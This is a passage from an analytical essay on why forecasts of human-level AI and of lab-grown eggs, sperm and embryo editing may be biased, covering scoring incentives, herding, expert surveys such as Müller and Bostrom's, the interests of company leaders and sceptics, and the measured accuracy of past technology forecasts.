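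The distortion also did not vary much with how many forecasts a person had made. If forecasters were exploiting the scoring system, one might expect those with the most practice to exploit it more. The mathematics of the incentive is sound and the Metaculus gap is real, but impatience probably explains only part of the gap.

### Does the effect reach surveys that nobody scores?

AI Impacts doesn't score its respondents, and its 2016 survey was confidential. A researcher who wrote 2040 gains nothing if HLMI arrives in 2035, so the survey lacks the incentive that Hoga and Lehmann describe. That incentive could influence the answers only indirectly, for example if respondents repeat dates they have defended in public.

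The Metaculus result could still matter for these surveys. If the gap comes from overestimating change, it reflects a mistaken belief that would remain even without rewards. So the less the gap comes from impatience, the more likely it is to affect anonymous surveys.

Public statements are more exposed to this bias. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of a public intellectual who shares a prediction on social media and looks insightful if it soon comes true, even though nobody keeps a formal score. Metaculus questions about reproduction fit the theory even better, because a first birth has no set date and the site awards points when it happens. Impatience could help explain why the site's dates for a first baby from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm are hard to reconcile with the scientists' more cautious expectations, though the forecasters may also have had substantive reasons for their dates.

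### Staying near the consensus

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories of how concern for reputation can distort forecasts. In one, forecasters want to look well informed, so they shift their forecasts toward the consensus. In the other, they compete to be the most accurate forecaster, which leads them to move away from it.

Wanting to look well informed can make a forecaster dishonest, even though an honest forecast is the most accurate one available. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that readers already know the consensus, so they judge a forecaster by what she seems to have known beyond it.

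Suppose the consensus date for a technology is 2050, and an expert's private evidence taken alone points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so she expects 2040. If she publishes 2040, readers who trust her can infer that her own evidence pointed to 2030. But because she expects the technology in 2040, she expects that evidence to look ten years off. She would seem better informed if readers thought it had pointed to 2040. To give that impression, she has to publish 2045, halfway between the consensus and 2040.

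Readers may learn to expect this, which makes exact dates much less informative. In the version that Marinovic and colleagues describe, the expert can credibly convey that her evidence points earlier than the consensus, but not how much earlier.

The pressure to stay near the consensus depends on there being a firm one. In a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, participants made reports to evaluators, who then compared the reports with the truth. Participants were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain to begin with. If the same holds for forecasters, this pressure should distort dates for human-level AI less than forecasts of next year's economic growth. A widely quoted survey median could strengthen the pressure, though, by giving cautious forecasters a safe number to repeat.

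### Standing out from the crowd

In a contest with a single prize, repeating the consensus is a bad strategy because a forecaster who turns out to be right must share the credit with everyone who made the same forecast. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models this incentive among forecasters who all have the same information and beliefs. Their employers reward both accuracy and publicity, and those who predict the right value split the publicity equally.

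Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If their only reward is publicity, shared among those who predict correctly, 50 will predict 2%, 25 will predict 1% and 25 will predict 3%. Nobody can then do better by switching, because each group's chance of being right is proportional to its size. A newspaper would report that the forecasters disagree, although all 100 hold the same view.

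Laster and colleagues still expect the average of these forecasts to be unbiased when high and low outcomes are equally likely. If too many people predict high growth, some gain by switching to low forecasts, which fewer people are making.

That reassurance doesn't extend to technology dates, because the prize for predicting a distant date comes late. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that a technology is equally likely to arrive in each of the next five decades. If they didn't care when the prize came, 20 would choose each decade. If they discount the future at 3% a year, about 33 will choose the first decade and only 10 the last. The single impatient forecaster in the table above reported the same proportions. Neither paper combines the models in this way, but the result follows from their assumptions. Competition for attention, which only spreads out forecasts of growth, could therefore also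 make the average technology date too early.

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms made for a business newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent consultants, who depend on publicity, to stray furthest from the consensus, and manufacturers, who use forecasts for internal planning, to stray least. The consultants' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the manufacturers'.

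Straying from the consensus didn't improve accuracy. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first decade and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

These figures fit the publicity model, but the consultants also made the largest errors. They may have had less information than the manufacturers, or more confidence in what they had, and an overconfident forecaster strays from the consensus even when not seeking publicity.

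Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann's study of forecasts of US Treasury bill interest rates, which Laster and colleagues describe, leaves the same doubt. For every 0.1 percentage points that a forecaster went above the previous month's consensus, the forecast error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so more than half of the typical departure was a mistake. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought strategy could hardly explain this, because forecasters who stray from the consensus look incompetent. Laster and colleagues replied that an occasional win makes up for looking incompetent.

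### Who can afford to be bold?

Which pressure is stronger may depend on a forecaster's career stage. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that people follow the crowd because a mistake that everyone makes does little harm to any one person's reputation. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole argued in 1996 that newcomers instead exaggerate their own information to look like fast learners, while established people resist changing their minds because a change would suggest they had been wrong before.

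Evidence from stockbroking mostly suggests that career incentives encourage inexperienced forecasters to be cautious. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts who predict company profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, even when accuracy was the same, after bold forecasts.

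In a 1998 working paper, Hong and colleagues found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus and published sooner. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience or a good past record. Some of that boldness may be justified, since people with better information have good reason to depart from the consensus.

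If AI or germline researchers behave like analysts, senior researchers will give more extreme dates, both early and late, and their average may be the same as everyone else's. The tests in the previous section would have missed this because they measured the link between age and the average date. A better test would compare how widely senior and junior researchers' dates vary.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a broker can check an analyst's forecast within a few months and dismiss the analyst if it was wrong. A young researcher who predicts in 2026 that HLMI will arrive in 2045 doesn't face that risk early in her career, because nobody will know yet whether she was wrong. Her colleagues can still judge the date the day she announces it, so if she fears anything, it would be sounding foolish now.

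### What attention and money reward

A correct dramatic prediction makes a person famous, but *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, shows why it is poor evidence of skill. If 90 careful forecasters stay near the consensus and ten reckless ones name dramatic dates more or less at random, then when a technology arrives startlingly early, anyone who predicted it will be among the reckless ten.

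Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes a study of three years of quarterly interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts who had succeeded by going against the majority were the worst forecasters over the long run. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* reports the same pattern in two laboratory experiments.

The press makes bold forecasts safer by celebrating forecasters who turn out to be right and not criticizing those who turn out to be wrong. Laster and colleagues point out that business publications have good reason to do this, because firms would stop contributing forecasts if they were ridiculed after a bad year. They also mention a simpler possible reason, that journalists want someone they can call for a reliably extreme view. A person known for predicting human-level AI within three years, or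 for saying it will never come, can fill that role without being right.

Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate stock analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus tended to make better career moves. For analysts who covered shares that their own employer was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more.

Laster and colleagues cite Takatoshi Ito's finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. They looked for a similar lean in their own data and found almost none. The type of firm explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. But nearly every firm gains from strong growth, so their test had little conflict of interest to detect.

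Research funding creates a similar conflict. Grants usually last only a few years, and investors want their money back within a decade or so, so a scientist who said a treatment was forty years away would probably not be funded. Germline companies such as Manhattan Genomics and Preventive face this pressure when they seek investment, as does any AI start-up.

Promises to funders can mislead even when they are honest. "We could do this in seven years" often means seven years with enough money and staff. If a newspaper leaves out that condition, a reasonable estimate of what is possible becomes a forecast that is too early. Comparing the dates in grant applications with the same scientists' anonymous forecasts would show how much seeking funding shifts the dates, but nobody seems to have done this for AI or germline engineering.

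### Reasons to give a late date

Fear of being accused of hype pushes forecasts later, as Nils Nilsson suggested when he described AI researchers who try hard to stay respectable. Germline researchers have similar reasons to be careful. The Hinxton Group's predicted date range for lab-grown human eggs and sperm has already proved wrong, and desperate patients may plan their lives around what scientists tell the press.

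Stigma is a stronger motive in germline research than in AI. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing gene editing for patients' own cells, wrote in *Nature* with four colleagues that scientists should not edit the DNA of human reproductive cells, partly because public anger could hold back treatments whose effects aren't inherited. Scientists in that position have reason to describe heritable editing as remote, both to reassure the public and to distance themselves from people who want to do it, which became more important after He Jiankui was sentenced to prison.

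Researchers who want to avoid new regulation have another reason to give late dates, because governments are more likely to restrict or ban a technology that seems five years away than one that seems fifty years away. People who want restrictions have a reason to give early dates, and so do officials who would be blamed for being unprepared.

Both kinds of motive may have influenced participants at the 1998 symposium in Los Angeles. Gregory Stock's urgent language suited his hope of winning public acceptance. The scientists' cautious earliest date might have been strategic, but it also fairly reflected the laboratory work left to do.

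This evidence shows that germline researchers have motives to give late dates, but not that they have acted on them. The Hinxton Group's range, the only one from a group of specialists that can be scored, was too early. The scientists most worried about stigma may also prefer to give no date. Published forecasts would then come from people who mind stigma less, and the average could be earlier than the field's real opinion.

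If the same people gave later dates anonymously than in public, that would suggest attention and funding had been making their public dates too early. Earlier anonymous dates would suggest that fear of hype, stigma or regulation had been making the public ones too late.

### Changing when the reward arrives

Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to settle every forecast on a day fixed in advance. Metaculus could ask whether a baby from laboratory-grown eggs will have been born by 1 January 2034, and award no points until that day even if the birth comes in 2029. Asking the same question about 2030, 2040 and 2050 would give a rough version of the whole curve.

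Asking whether an event will happen by a fixed year does not prevent the distortion by itself. Many of the Metaculus questions that showed it already had a deadline, such as "before 2024", but the site awarded points as soon as the event happened. A website cannot delay informal rewards, because newspapers will praise a correct forecaster on the day of the event. Distant deadlines also reduce effort, since hardly anyone will work for points they will not receive until 2050.

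A website could instead make later rewards larger to cancel out the forecaster's impatience. At a discount rate of 3%, a reward paid after 50 years would have to be about 4.5 times as large as one paid today, and at 10% about 148 times as large. Nobody knows each forecaster's rate, and a wrong guess would leave some of the distortion or create the opposite one. Correcting the published forecasts afterwards has the same problem, because the analyst must know how far each person has strayed from the truth.

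Removing scores would remove the formal incentive, but also a reason to think hard, and the informal rewards of reputation would remain.

### Hiding names and scoring answers early

Anonymity weakens nearly all the reputational motives. An anonymous forecaster can't gain fame or lose respect by giving an early date, and doesn't need to stay near the consensus to protect a reputation. But anonymity doesn't reduce sincere wishful thinking, and someone who wants to influence regulation can still try to move the published median. Anonymity may also be hard to guarantee in a small field. Only a few laboratories lead research on human eggs and sperm, so a detailed answer could reveal who wrote it.

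Two other methods can score answers before the technology arrives. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed one, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Respondents give their own opinion and predict how everyone else will answer. An opinion earns points if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 40% of respondents say that HLMI will exist by 2045, when everyone had predicted that 30% would say so. Those who said yes score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30), or about +0.29, and those who said no score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), or about −0.15. Respondents also earn a separate score for predicting the group's answers well. Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes HLMI will exist by 2045 expects more people to agree with her than the doubters do, so she expects her true opinion to be more common than the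 group predicts.

Respondents get their points as soon as the survey closes, so impatience doesn't affect their answers. But the serum rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so if nearly all AI researchers expect HLMI too early, they will score well by honestly reporting that belief. The proof also assumes many respondents who start from similar background beliefs. Respondents also have to trust a formula that most of them will find obscure.

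In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another group with a good record. If each group thinks the other is trying to find the truth, the easiest way to predict the other's answer is to find the truth too. Forecasters can be scored within weeks.

The method fails when both groups share a bias, since each is then rewarded for matching the other's mistake. It also discourages people from using information that only they have. A scientist who had just seen human cells complete a stage that had always failed in the laboratory might privately move her date five years earlier. The other group wouldn't have heard about the result, so to score well she would have to give the old date.

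## Do people who work on a technology expect it sooner than outsiders?

If hope and rewards make forecasts earlier, people who work on a technology should give earlier dates than everyone else. The economist Gunther Tichy looked for this gap in two large Delphi surveys from the 1990s and found that the more respondents claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it (*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, 2002).

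The German survey, from 1993, took most of its questions from a Japanese survey of 1,150 topics. *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* reports that experts judged how important each development was, when between 1995 and 2020 it would arrive, and what obstacles it faced. The Austrian survey, which ended in 1998, was more practical. It put two rounds of questions to 1,127 people from science, business, public administration and user groups, according to *Delphi Austria*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' page on the project. They assessed nearly 300 innovations that seemed especially important for the next 15 years, in fields such as organic food, transport and medical technology for older people.

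Tichy relied on respondents' ratings of their own knowledge, and concluded that such ratings are a sound way to choose experts. Among people who gave themselves the top rating, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. He attributes the specialists' optimism to their personal involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to adopt it. For example, a materials scientist may know how a new alloy behaves but have little idea why factories would hesitate to buy it.

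Confidence could also explain a link between self-rated knowledge and optimism. A confident person may claim more knowledge and expect more success without being more involved in the technology than a modest colleague.

Tichy's comparison shows that specialists differ from other experts, but not that the specialists are wrong. Many of the forecast dates had not yet arrived when he published, so calling the gap a bias assumes that the less specialised experts were closer to the truth. The gap was largest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, so it may be smaller for human-level AI or germline engineering than for organic food.

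Specialists can also gain influence as a Delphi survey goes on. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined the next German survey, Delphi '98. In most of its 12 fields, people with less expertise were more likely to drop out before the second round, and people with more expertise were less willing to move toward the average. Suppose 100 specialists expect an innovation in 10 years and 100 other experts expect it in 14, for an average of 12. If 80 specialists and 50 others return, the average falls to about 11.5 although nobody has changed their mind. If those 50 then move halfway toward the old average, to 13 years, and the specialists don't move, the average falls to about 11.2.

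Insiders could give earlier dates for at least four reasons: optimists choose the field, optimists are more willing to answer surveys, insiders have better information, or insiders have something to gain.

### Do experts expect what they hope for?

Delphi surveys offer some evidence that hope influences forecasts. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six of them and found that participants gave higher probabilities to events they wanted than to events they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to events they didn't want. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

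A small change in an expert's probabilities can move her median forecast by years. Suppose she believes a technology has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040. If hope adds ten percentage points to each figure, her median moves from 2040 to about halfway between 2037 and 2038.

But the link between hope and estimated probability doesn't prove that hope came first. People work harder to bring about events they want, so those events may really be more likely. Someone convinced that a technology is coming may also learn to like the idea.

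*Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* treats desirability bias, like framing and anchoring, as an error in people's initial estimates. Group feedback can't remove an error that everyone shares, so Ecken and colleagues worry most about panels whose members all want the same outcome, as people in many research fields largely do.

A generally hopeful outlook seems to affect forecasts less than a wish for one particular technology. Blind, Cuhls and Grupp (2001), in *Personal attitudes in the assessment of the future of science and technology*, used more than 2,300 answers from Delphi '98 to sort experts into five types by their views of large economic, social, political and environmental trends. The types generally gave similar forecasts for science and technology, though they differed on some topics. The mix of types varied significantly among the 12 fields, which fits the idea that optimists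 choose their field, but these differences did not generally affect the forecasts.

### General-AI researchers and the rest of the field

Müller and Bostrom provide the best comparison of specialisms within AI. They put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person in the majority of occupations. One group had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for research that aims directly at general abilities instead of narrow tasks. The others were the 100 most-cited AI authors, members of a Greek AI association, and participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Many in this last group doubted claims of easy progress.

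| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The AGI researchers' median date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' date. The median wait, counted from when each group answered, was about 28 years for the AGI researchers and about 37 for the most-cited authors.

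The mean dates for the same question were nearly identical, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors. A few very late dates pull both means far beyond the medians, and with groups this small the standard error of the difference between the means is about 27 years. The typical AGI researcher in the sample gave an earlier date, but the data can't show that the two communities differed by ten years, or even five.

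The AGI researchers gave higher probabilities than the most-cited authors to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run effects of HLMI. On average, they gave a 28% chance of an extremely good effect, compared with 20% among the most-cited authors, and a 24% chance of an extremely bad one, meaning an existential catastrophe, compared with 8%. If they expected HLMI early because they wanted it, many of them wanted it despite considering it very dangerous.

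The two groups also disagreed about how machines would become intelligent. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into a computer), while none of the most-cited authors did. This suggests that AGI conferences attract people with distinctive beliefs. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so favoring brain emulation doesn't explain the AGI group's earlier median.

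Differences in response rates affected the combined result more clearly. The AGI group received 20% of the invitations and sent 42% of the replies, while the Greek association received 46% and sent 15%. The median of all 170 replies was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although each of the other three groups had a median of 2048 or later. Many AGI researchers had met Müller and Bostrom at conferences the two had organised or hosted, which probably helps explain why so many replied.

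### What can three late replies settle?

People who think human-level AI is far away, or a confused idea, may not bother to answer a survey about when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1970s that AI research was failing, refused to take part in one such survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

To check whether non-response had distorted their results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date decades later than that group's median, while the two most-cited authors gave dates about 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom warned that the sample was too small to judge confidently, but said they found no support for the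 worry that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later.

That is true, but they would have had little chance of finding any. If 70% of the non-respondents would have given dates later than their group's median, a random sample of three would still include at most one such person 22% of the time. The three were not a random sample either, because 25 of the 28 refused again, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's objection had the same reason to refuse both requests.

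About 70 of the 100 most-cited authors did not answer the survey. If 51 of them believed high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would never arrive, the median for all 100 would be "never" instead of 2050. Nothing suggests that opinion was so lopsided, but three emails are not enough to rule it out.

Müller and Bostrom published the results of an older vote that gives some idea of the answers an email survey might miss. In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research voted in the hall. Of 123 voters, 50 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. In the 2012–13 survey, only 7 of 170 people ticked "never" for the 50% date. Most of the difference may be because the 2006 question set a higher bar by covering every aspect of intelligence. But it is easier to ignore an email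 than to sit out a vote in the hall, so the vote probably captured more of the sceptics.

Predictions that experts volunteer may be even less representative. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a blog post written on Kaj Sotala's behalf, raises this possibility, but its only evidence is a poll of AI specialists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Of the 63 answers it lists, 46 put adult-level AI 50 years away or more. This is much longer than the 15 to 25 years common in public statements, but one poll can't show that surveys always give later dates.

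### When outsiders give the earlier date

Outside forecasters do not consistently expect human-level AI later than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster's date was three years earlier than the median expert's. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, earlier than the AI Impacts respondents' most recent estimate of 2042. Part of that gap comes from definitions, because the Metaculus question has an easier threshold than HLMI.

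Metaculus users also expect the first birth from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm sooner than Katsuhiko Hayashi's team does.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against Tichy than they look. The institute's experts include economists and policy researchers, who don't build AI. Metaculus users chose to forecast technology, so they may be keener on it than the general public. Sarma and colleagues add that people who bet on prediction markets may hold stakes in AI companies and want to influence the price. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's staff were far more likely than the American public to expect Nobel-level AI by 2030. Company employees may therefore expect AI earlier than the public does, even if academic specialists don't expect it earlier than enthusiastic amateurs.

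Forecasts also differ widely among people who do the same kind of work. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from all other regions combined. This gap, based on a question that 1,714 people answered, is about as large as the one between Müller and Bostrom's AGI researchers and most-cited authors. National attitudes to AI could explain it, but so could differences in age, employer or area of research.

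In the 1990s, the Japanese institute NISTEP and the German institute Fraunhofer ISI compared their countries' Delphi surveys and found general agreement on when important technologies would arrive, so geography doesn't always affect forecasts this much.

### How much more do insiders know?

AI companies have information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies own the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as records of code changes and internal measures of productivity. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model do a week of her work has good reason to expect human-level AI sooner than a professor who has only used the public version.

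Inside knowledge may move everyone's forecast earlier, but insiders still disagree considerably about the date. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

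Outsiders also get much of their evidence from insiders. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which companies influenced the tests that others use to follow progress. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one it released. If outsiders rely on results like these, their forecasts could also become too early, and they would then agree with insiders for a bad reason.

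### What would each speaker gain or lose?

A statement is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests, but most statements about AI dates bring both gains and costs.

| Speaker | Statement | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| company leader | human-level AI is a few years away | investment, recruits, attention from governments | stricter regulation, a visible failure |
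| company leader | the whole industry should slow down | a reputation for care, rules that also bind rivals | lost revenue, unhappy investors |
| employee | my employer should slow down | respect from colleagues and the public | promotion, the value of company shares |
| former employee | human-level AI is still a few years away | an audience, money for a new venture | industry contacts, sometimes shares |
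| sceptic | human-level AI is decades away or impossible | an audience, support for rival methods | embarrassment if it arrives |

According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of the most advanced AI companies said in early 2026 that they expected human-level AI within one to four years. In a 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It also called for tighter controls on chip exports and a large expansion of the electricity supply. A near date made both requests seem more urgent, and both would help an American AI company. But a company concerned only with publicity would probably have avoided a prediction that everyone could check so soon.

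Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away. He too has an interest in the success of AI, so that interest alone doesn't lead to one particular date. But Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its other profits, while Anthropic depends on outside investors and so has more to gain from an early date. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore as consistent with self-interest as with honest disagreement.

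Leaders may also have held their beliefs before they had anything to gain. Someone who thought human-level AI was fifty years away would be unlikely to start a company to build it. A founder's forecast is therefore more likely to be sincere, but it is also less informative, because people who expected the technology later probably wouldn't have become founders.

### Asking for slower development

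Employees and executives at AI companies asked in 2026 for slower development, which seems to conflict with their financial interests. A company that delays its own product loses sales to competitors, but it loses less if the whole industry slows down, and may gain if it is behind or if new rules would be harder for smaller firms to follow.

Elon Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He set up his own AI company, xAI, the same year. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. He may well have been worried about the danger too, but we can't tell his motive from the signature alone.

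A request that goes against someone's own interests is mainly evidence of whether they believe what they say. Suppose a reader thinks an executive who gives an early date is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating. If sincere executives are three times as likely as exaggerating ones to ask for a slowdown, such a request should raise the reader's confidence in the executive's sincerity from 50% to 75%. It should raise confidence in the date by much less, because a sincere executive can still be wrong.

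Employees' requests for slower development are stronger evidence of sincerity when slowing down would reduce the value of their shares. Such requests don't necessarily mean that the employees expect high-level machine intelligence soon. A worker may want slower development because today's systems could already cause cyberattacks or job losses, while expecting high-level machine intelligence to take another thirty years.

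### People who leave and keep their dates

If a salary or shares made people exaggerate how soon a technology will arrive, they should give later dates after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take away such shares. In 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years.

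Kokotajlo also had short timelines before he joined OpenAI. In 2021, he had already published a scenario of rapid AI progress up to 2026. His original view can't have come from owning OpenAI's shares or knowing its secrets, so he is a good example of someone who already expected fast progress when he joined the field.

People who leave an AI company can still have an interest in promoting short timelines. Kokotajlo now leads a small research organisation whose influence depends partly on people taking short timelines seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, published a long essay predicting human-level AI by about 2027 and then started an investment fund focused on AI. He now has more direct financial reasons to promote that view than many employees do.

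Press coverage of departing staff is also selective. A researcher who resigns and warns that AI will soon surpass humans makes the news, while one who leaves because progress seems slow probably gets no coverage. To find out whether leaving changes people's forecasts, someone would have to survey a company's staff anonymously and survey the same people again a year later, including everyone who had left.

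### Do sceptics have interests too?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He has proposed a design that learns abstract representations of the world by observation, and in late 2025 he left Meta to found a company based on it. His scepticism about language models helps him raise money for an alternative, just as forecasting an early date for human-level AI helps the leader of a language-model company raise money.

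LeCun's forecasts are closer to his opponents' than his reputation suggests. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. He has a financial interest in which method works, so that interest is more relevant to his criticism of language models than to his timeline.

Dreyfus had built much of his reputation on criticising AI, although he had no rival product. Admitting that AI might succeed within decades would have undermined a position he had defended for forty years. An academic who lacks the computing power to train large models may also prefer to believe that making models larger isn't enough. These motives don't make the sceptics' arguments wrong, just as owning shares doesn't make an engineer's forecast wrong.

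Sceptics can also claim more certainty than they have. *Overconfident Pessimism* criticises scientists who say that nobody can predict when a technology will arrive and then insist that it can't arrive soon. If nobody can predict the date, it could be soon. The same reasoning applies to a company leader who admits that AI progress is uncertain but rules out a delay of twenty years.

### Companies working on eggs, sperm and embryos

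Companies in germline engineering have mixed incentives as well. Conception, a Californian start-up that is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, can attract investors and would-be patients by predicting an early date. But those patients could postpone ordinary fertility treatment because of the prediction, and if the company then missed its date, they would be much angrier than a software firm's customers would be about a delay.

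Embryo-editing companies have more reason to avoid naming a date. Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 and said it would first investigate whether embryo editing can be safe. This caution may be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants to avoid a ban.

Opponents of embryo editing have their own interests. The three professional bodies that called for a ten-year moratorium in 2025 represent people who work on cell and gene therapy, much of it for existing patients. Like Edward Lanphier, these people have reason to fear a public backlash against such treatments. They also understand the risks better than most people, so their warning could reflect expertise, self-interest or both.

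## How accurate have past technology forecasts and their ranges been?

Insiders' early dates reflect a bias only if they turn out to be too early more often than too late. Several researchers have checked large collections of old forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from how they scored the forecasts.

### How to score a date

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether the event had happened by the forecast year. If experts predicted a technology for 2000, they get the same score whether it arrived in 1999 or 1970. This method can therefore show that forecasters were too optimistic, but not that they were too cautious.

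A stricter rule requires the event to fall close to the forecast year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the technology would have to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would pass the simple rule but fail this one.

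Measured accuracy also depends on the year in which forecasts are scored. Suppose experts in 2020 predict that 31 technologies will each arrive in 2040, and one then arrives every year from 2025 to 2055. On average the experts are exactly right. But someone who checks at the end of 2030 will find only six arrivals, on average 12.5 years early, and conclude that the experts were far too cautious. The other 25 have no arrival date yet, so they drop out of the calculation.

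Scoring only forecasts whose dates have passed, and counting those that haven't come true as misses, avoids this mistake, but the size of some errors is still unknown. For example, the Hinxton Group's forecast for laboratory-grown eggs and sperm is at least three years too early and could turn out to be thirty years too early.

### Four collections of old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions by Americans with what happened, and covers the earliest forecasts of the four studies in the table. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checks a famous list of forecasts from 1967. The table compares their results with those of the two more recent studies.

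| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890–1940 | varied | fulfilled, or on the way to it | under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | 33 | good average rating from eight judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology forecasts | 1–10 | event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
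| Fye and colleagues | dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | 20–30 | technology exists, with partial credit | 76% |

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright's judges gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation and to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

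Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were nearly certain of their forecasts. Getting 45% right wouldn't be bad for forecasts that radical if they had been less certain. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed less likely innovations, on which they would take even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that, they gave each item a chance above 83%.

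This evidence calls for some care, partly because Kahn and Wiener denied that their book was an attempt to predict the future, although much of it reads like one. Also, nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so we don't know how hard they were to predict. Predicting that businesses would use a lot of computers, for example, was probably easy.

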